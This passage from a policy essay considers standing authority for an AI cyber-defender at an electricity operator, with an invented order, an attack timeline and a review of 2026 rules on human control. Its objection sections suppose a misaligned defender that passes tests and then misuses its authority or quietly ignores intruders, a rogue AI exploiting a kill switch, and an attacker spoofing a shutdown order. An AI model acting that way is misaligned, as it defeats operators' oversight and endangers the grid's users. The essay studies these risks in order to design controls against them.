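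AI developers have a similar gap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold in companies' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Without an agreed threshold, people have to argue about whether there is an emergency while the AI is still spreading.

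### A standing order for an electricity operator

The invented order below shows what an operator would have to decide. The company has an office network for email and billing, and a control network from which staff open and close switches at substations. A guarded gateway connects the two. People work in the control room day and night.

| | Immediate containment | Wider containment | Action outside the network |
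|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two independent signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unfamiliar computer and an attempt to copy stored passwords | A suspected intruder tries to reach the control network | None that permits action without approval |
| Permitted action | Isolate computers, lock accounts, and block new logins through the gateway for five minutes | Close the gateway completely | Give the evidence to staff |
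| Permitted targets | Up to ten office computers and ten accounts an hour, and the gateway once an hour | The gateway | None without written approval |
| Duty to call | Act first and report within a minute | Sound an alarm in the control room and wait five minutes for an objection | Wait for approval from a named manager, who must check that the action is legal |

The other parts of the authority are the same throughout:

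- **Holder:** One version of one AI model, running on the operator's own machines. A new version needs a new grant.
- **Sub-delegation:** None. The defender may not start other agents or share its access.
- **Reporting:** The firewall keeps its own log of every command. A person reviews each isolation by the end of the next day.
- **Expiry:** The authority lapses after 90 days unless a named executive reads the log and signs again.
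- **Withdrawal:** A physical switch in the control room cuts the defender off from the firewall. Computers it has already isolated stay isolated until a person restores them.

The defender can never open or close a switch at a substation. It also may not touch a list of other equipment, including the telephone system, the control room's screens and the computers of the staff who would respond to an attack. The defender doesn't hold the passwords for any of its commands, so it sends each request to a small separate program. That program checks requests against the limits and blocks any that exceed them, such as an eleventh isolation in the same hour.

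The five-minute rule treats silence as consent. If the wait is the same, a rule that requires approval and a rule that allows objections give different results only when nobody answers. Suppose closing the gateway by mistake does 10 units of harm and letting an intruder into the control network does 500. If nobody answers, closing the gateway is the better choice whenever the chance of a real attack is above 10/510, or about 2%. Disabling a computer in another country by mistake could do far more harm than the action was meant to prevent, so that should require explicit approval.

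An objection counts only if someone presses a button in the control room, since an intruder could send a fake one by email. If the alarm fails to sound, the defender may still close the gateway when the five minutes are up, but it may not repeat the mistake in the nuclear instructions for the Atlantic by treating the failure as a sign of attack.

This version of the order wouldn't work for a small company with nobody awake at night, because the five-minute wait would delay the response without giving anyone a real chance to object.

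### A real attack and a false alarm

The same order can play out in two ways, depending on who has set off the trigger.

| Time | Real attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | A hostile agent logs in with a supplier's stolen password and copies other passwords from a server | In a storm, an engineer logs in from home on a borrowed laptop and copies a server's settings, which include passwords |
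| 2:11 | The defender isolates the server and locks the supplier's account | The defender isolates the server and locks the engineer's account |
| 2:12 | The agent tries a copied password at the gateway; the defender blocks new logins and sounds the alarm | A colleague tries the gateway with one of the copied passwords; the defender blocks new logins and sounds the alarm |
| 2:14 | The agent takes over a connection that an engineer had left open through the gateway | The shift supervisor knows about the repair and objects, so logins resume |
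| 2:15 | The supervisor finds no planned work and closes the gateway early | The duty officer starts checking the server |
| 2:20 | The defender traces the agent's instructions to a dental clinic's server abroad and tells staff | The duty officer restores the server and the account |

In the real attack, immediate containment slowed the agent but didn't stop it, because the block on new logins didn't affect a connection that was already open. The supervisor ended the attack by closing the gateway about a minute after the agent got through. If nobody had answered, the gateway would have closed at 2:17. An agent that acts every two seconds could have taken 90 steps in the three minutes before then, perhaps enough to open a switch.

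A shorter wait would reduce that risk but leave the supervisor less time to recognise a false alarm. The operator could do better by making idle connections through the gateway expire, which would have removed the agent's way in.

The hostile agent is still running on the clinic's server at 2:20 and may move on to another electricity company. The ban on action outside the network leaves this risk in place, but the ban seems justified because the clinic has not agreed to any such action and its patients may depend on that server. The duty officer can warn other operators by telephone within minutes, and the operator could later ask the clinic, the police or the government programme for disrupting foreign criminals to deal with the server.

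The engineer lost about ten minutes to the false alarm, and the colleague lost two. If the supervisor had been on the telephone to repair crews and missed the alarm, the gateway would have closed to every engineer working from home, on the night the city most needed them. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on the weather, but the order is written as if it were always the same.

The operator could suspend automatic closure during storms, but attackers could then wait for a storm to strike. Putting a second person on duty whose main job is to answer the alarm would be safer.

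### If nobody can verify the defender

The most serious objection is that the operator can't tell whether its defender is aligned. A misaligned system might behave well in every test and then misuse its authority when it mattered.

The best reply is that the order doesn't depend much on the defender's motives, because a separate program enforces the limits. A disloyal defender that isolated ten computers an hour through an eight-hour night would disconnect 80. It could also close the gateway if nobody objected. This would disrupt the staff's work the next morning, but the defender could not switch off the power.

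This reply covers only the actions the defender takes. A misaligned defender could also ignore an intruder, and no limit on isolations would prevent that. The operator therefore needs another way to detect intruders, and people should recheck a sample of the alerts the defender dismissed.

Tight limits also hamper a loyal defender. If an intruder has already reached 80 computers, a defender that can act on only ten an hour won't stop the attack. Vermeer's worry about the hunter/killer AI therefore applies on a small scale too, and someone must be reachable to raise the limit during an attack.

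### If an attacker takes over the defender

Anyone who tricks or takes control of a defender can use its authority, which is a good argument for giving software narrower powers than people usually have. An intruder who controls an administrator's account can often go anywhere on the network, whereas one who controls this defender can order only ten isolations an hour.

But to notice an intruder, the defender also has to read logs, lists of accounts and a map of the network, all of which would help someone planning a larger attack. The operator can hide passwords from the defender, but restricting its access much further would leave it unable to do its job. Limits on the defender's actions therefore protect better against sabotage than against spying.

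The means of stopping the defender is another weak point. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI could find and exploit a kill switch in a tool built to fight it. A physical switch keeps out an intruder who has only a network connection, but the intruder could still telephone the supervisor in a convincing copy of the security chief's voice and order the defender stopped. The supervisor should have to ring the chief back on a known number before using the switch, unless the defender is clearly doing harm. This would briefly delay a genuine order, which the operator can accept because the defender's limits still apply in the meantime.

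### If many defenders make the same mistake

Suppose 50 electricity operators use similar orders, and each has a 1% chance a year of closing its gateway by mistake. On average there will be one mistaken closure every two years. If the mistakes are independent, they will almost always happen one at a time, and neighbouring companies can lend engineers. If all 50 use the same model and the mistake comes from a shared update, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 50 gateways close together, which would leave no company with engineers to spare.

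The operators can reduce this risk by using different models and installing updates at different times. They could also agree on an industry-wide limit on closures. After five closures in an hour, for example, the other 45 defenders would need a person's approval before closing a gateway.

These measures have weaknesses too. Models from different companies learn from much the same text, so they may misread the same evidence. A real attack on all 50 operators would look like a shared mistake, and the industry limit would then slow the defence when speed mattered most. A hostile agent that knew about the limit could provoke five closures and then attack the remaining companies. The operators could soften the limit so that it only calls in extra staff, but it would then protect less against a bad update. I would not call either version safe without knowing whether an industry-wide attack or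 a bad update is more likely.

### If a temporary power stays

The 90-day expiry is meant to prevent the order from staying in force by default, as the nuclear instructions did. The order lapses unless someone reads about the mistakes made under it and then decides to keep it.

An executive who has signed six times without trouble will probably sign a seventh time without reading much. The company may also come to depend on the defender, which is a more practical problem. If the defender handles most alerts at night, managers will be tempted to cut the night security team, and after that nobody can withdraw the authority without leaving the network unguarded. Air defence units had come to depend on their nuclear warheads in much the same way by 1962.

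The operator can slow this down by switching the defender off for one night a month and having people do its work. But these drills cost money and would be easy to cut after a few quiet years.

An expiry date also depends on people treating a missing approval as a refusal. A Pentagon memo of November 30, 2026 set deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. It called for talks with Congress about the command's powers but added that if legislation did not come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo is a recent example of officials planning what they will do if approval doesn't arrive. However, the planned talks concern powers to buy equipment and run the command more than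 authority to fire, and delegating powers the secretary already has may be lawful.

### Which current rules would allow the order

No rule yet deals directly with an order like this one. The four most relevant documents of 2026 cover the military, one company's models or countries that have not yet agreed, so none would bind a civilian electricity operator using another company's AI. It is still useful to check whether the order would comply with each of them.

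| Document | Whom it covers | Status | Would it allow the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's text | The Pentagon | Part of a bill | Probably |
| Presidential memorandum | National security agencies | In force | Yes, if the government controls the off switch |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's models | Draft | Probably |
| British proposal | Countries that sign up | A call for an agreement | It depends on the meaning of "control" |

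The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its text in June as part of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the text would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, intervene or end an operation, and take manual control if something fails. The systems would also have to give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The order has a counterpart for each requirement. Its alarm and switch let people intervene, and the firewall's log records what the defender did, though the operator would also have to record the evidence for each isolation.

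The text would also set up a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Evidence on standing authority comes mostly from disasters, so these reports could fill a gap. The text would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work against adversaries who adapt, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

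The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who had added the requirement for "ultimate human responsibility", voted against the bill, partly because of its $1.15 trillion cost (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills on October 15 in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. By then the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee's text. That month the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

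Kelly's provision would write the existing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons into law, so a new directive alone could not drop it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the provision would effectively override President Trump's June memorandum on military AI. That seems a little strong, because the policy already allows weapons that fire without a person approving each shot, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

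The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

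The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Correcting an action afterwards seems to satisfy this requirement. A military version of the order could therefore authorise an AI system to isolate computers first and report later, as long as commanders remained accountable for the result.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This prevents a supplier from switching off a defender during an attack, whether by mistake or in a dispute over its use. But the supplier may be the first to learn that its model has a dangerous fault, perhaps from another customer. An agency that stops the supplier from disabling the defender on its own needs someone on call who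 can receive that warning and act on it at once.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A defender following this code would stop at the edge of the operator's network and tell staff about the clinic's server, as the order requires. It might also shut down on the command of an intruder using a stolen administrator's account, so the operator would still need to define who may order a shutdown and how. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

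The British proposal is the broadest and the least settled. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British law.

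The electricity operator's order would comply if keeping control means that people set the limits beforehand and can stop the system at any time. If it means that a person must approve each action, the defender could not isolate even one computer without approval, and a strict reading would also rule out antivirus programs that quarantine files automatically. The negotiators will have to choose between these meanings or allow different ones depending on how much harm an action does.
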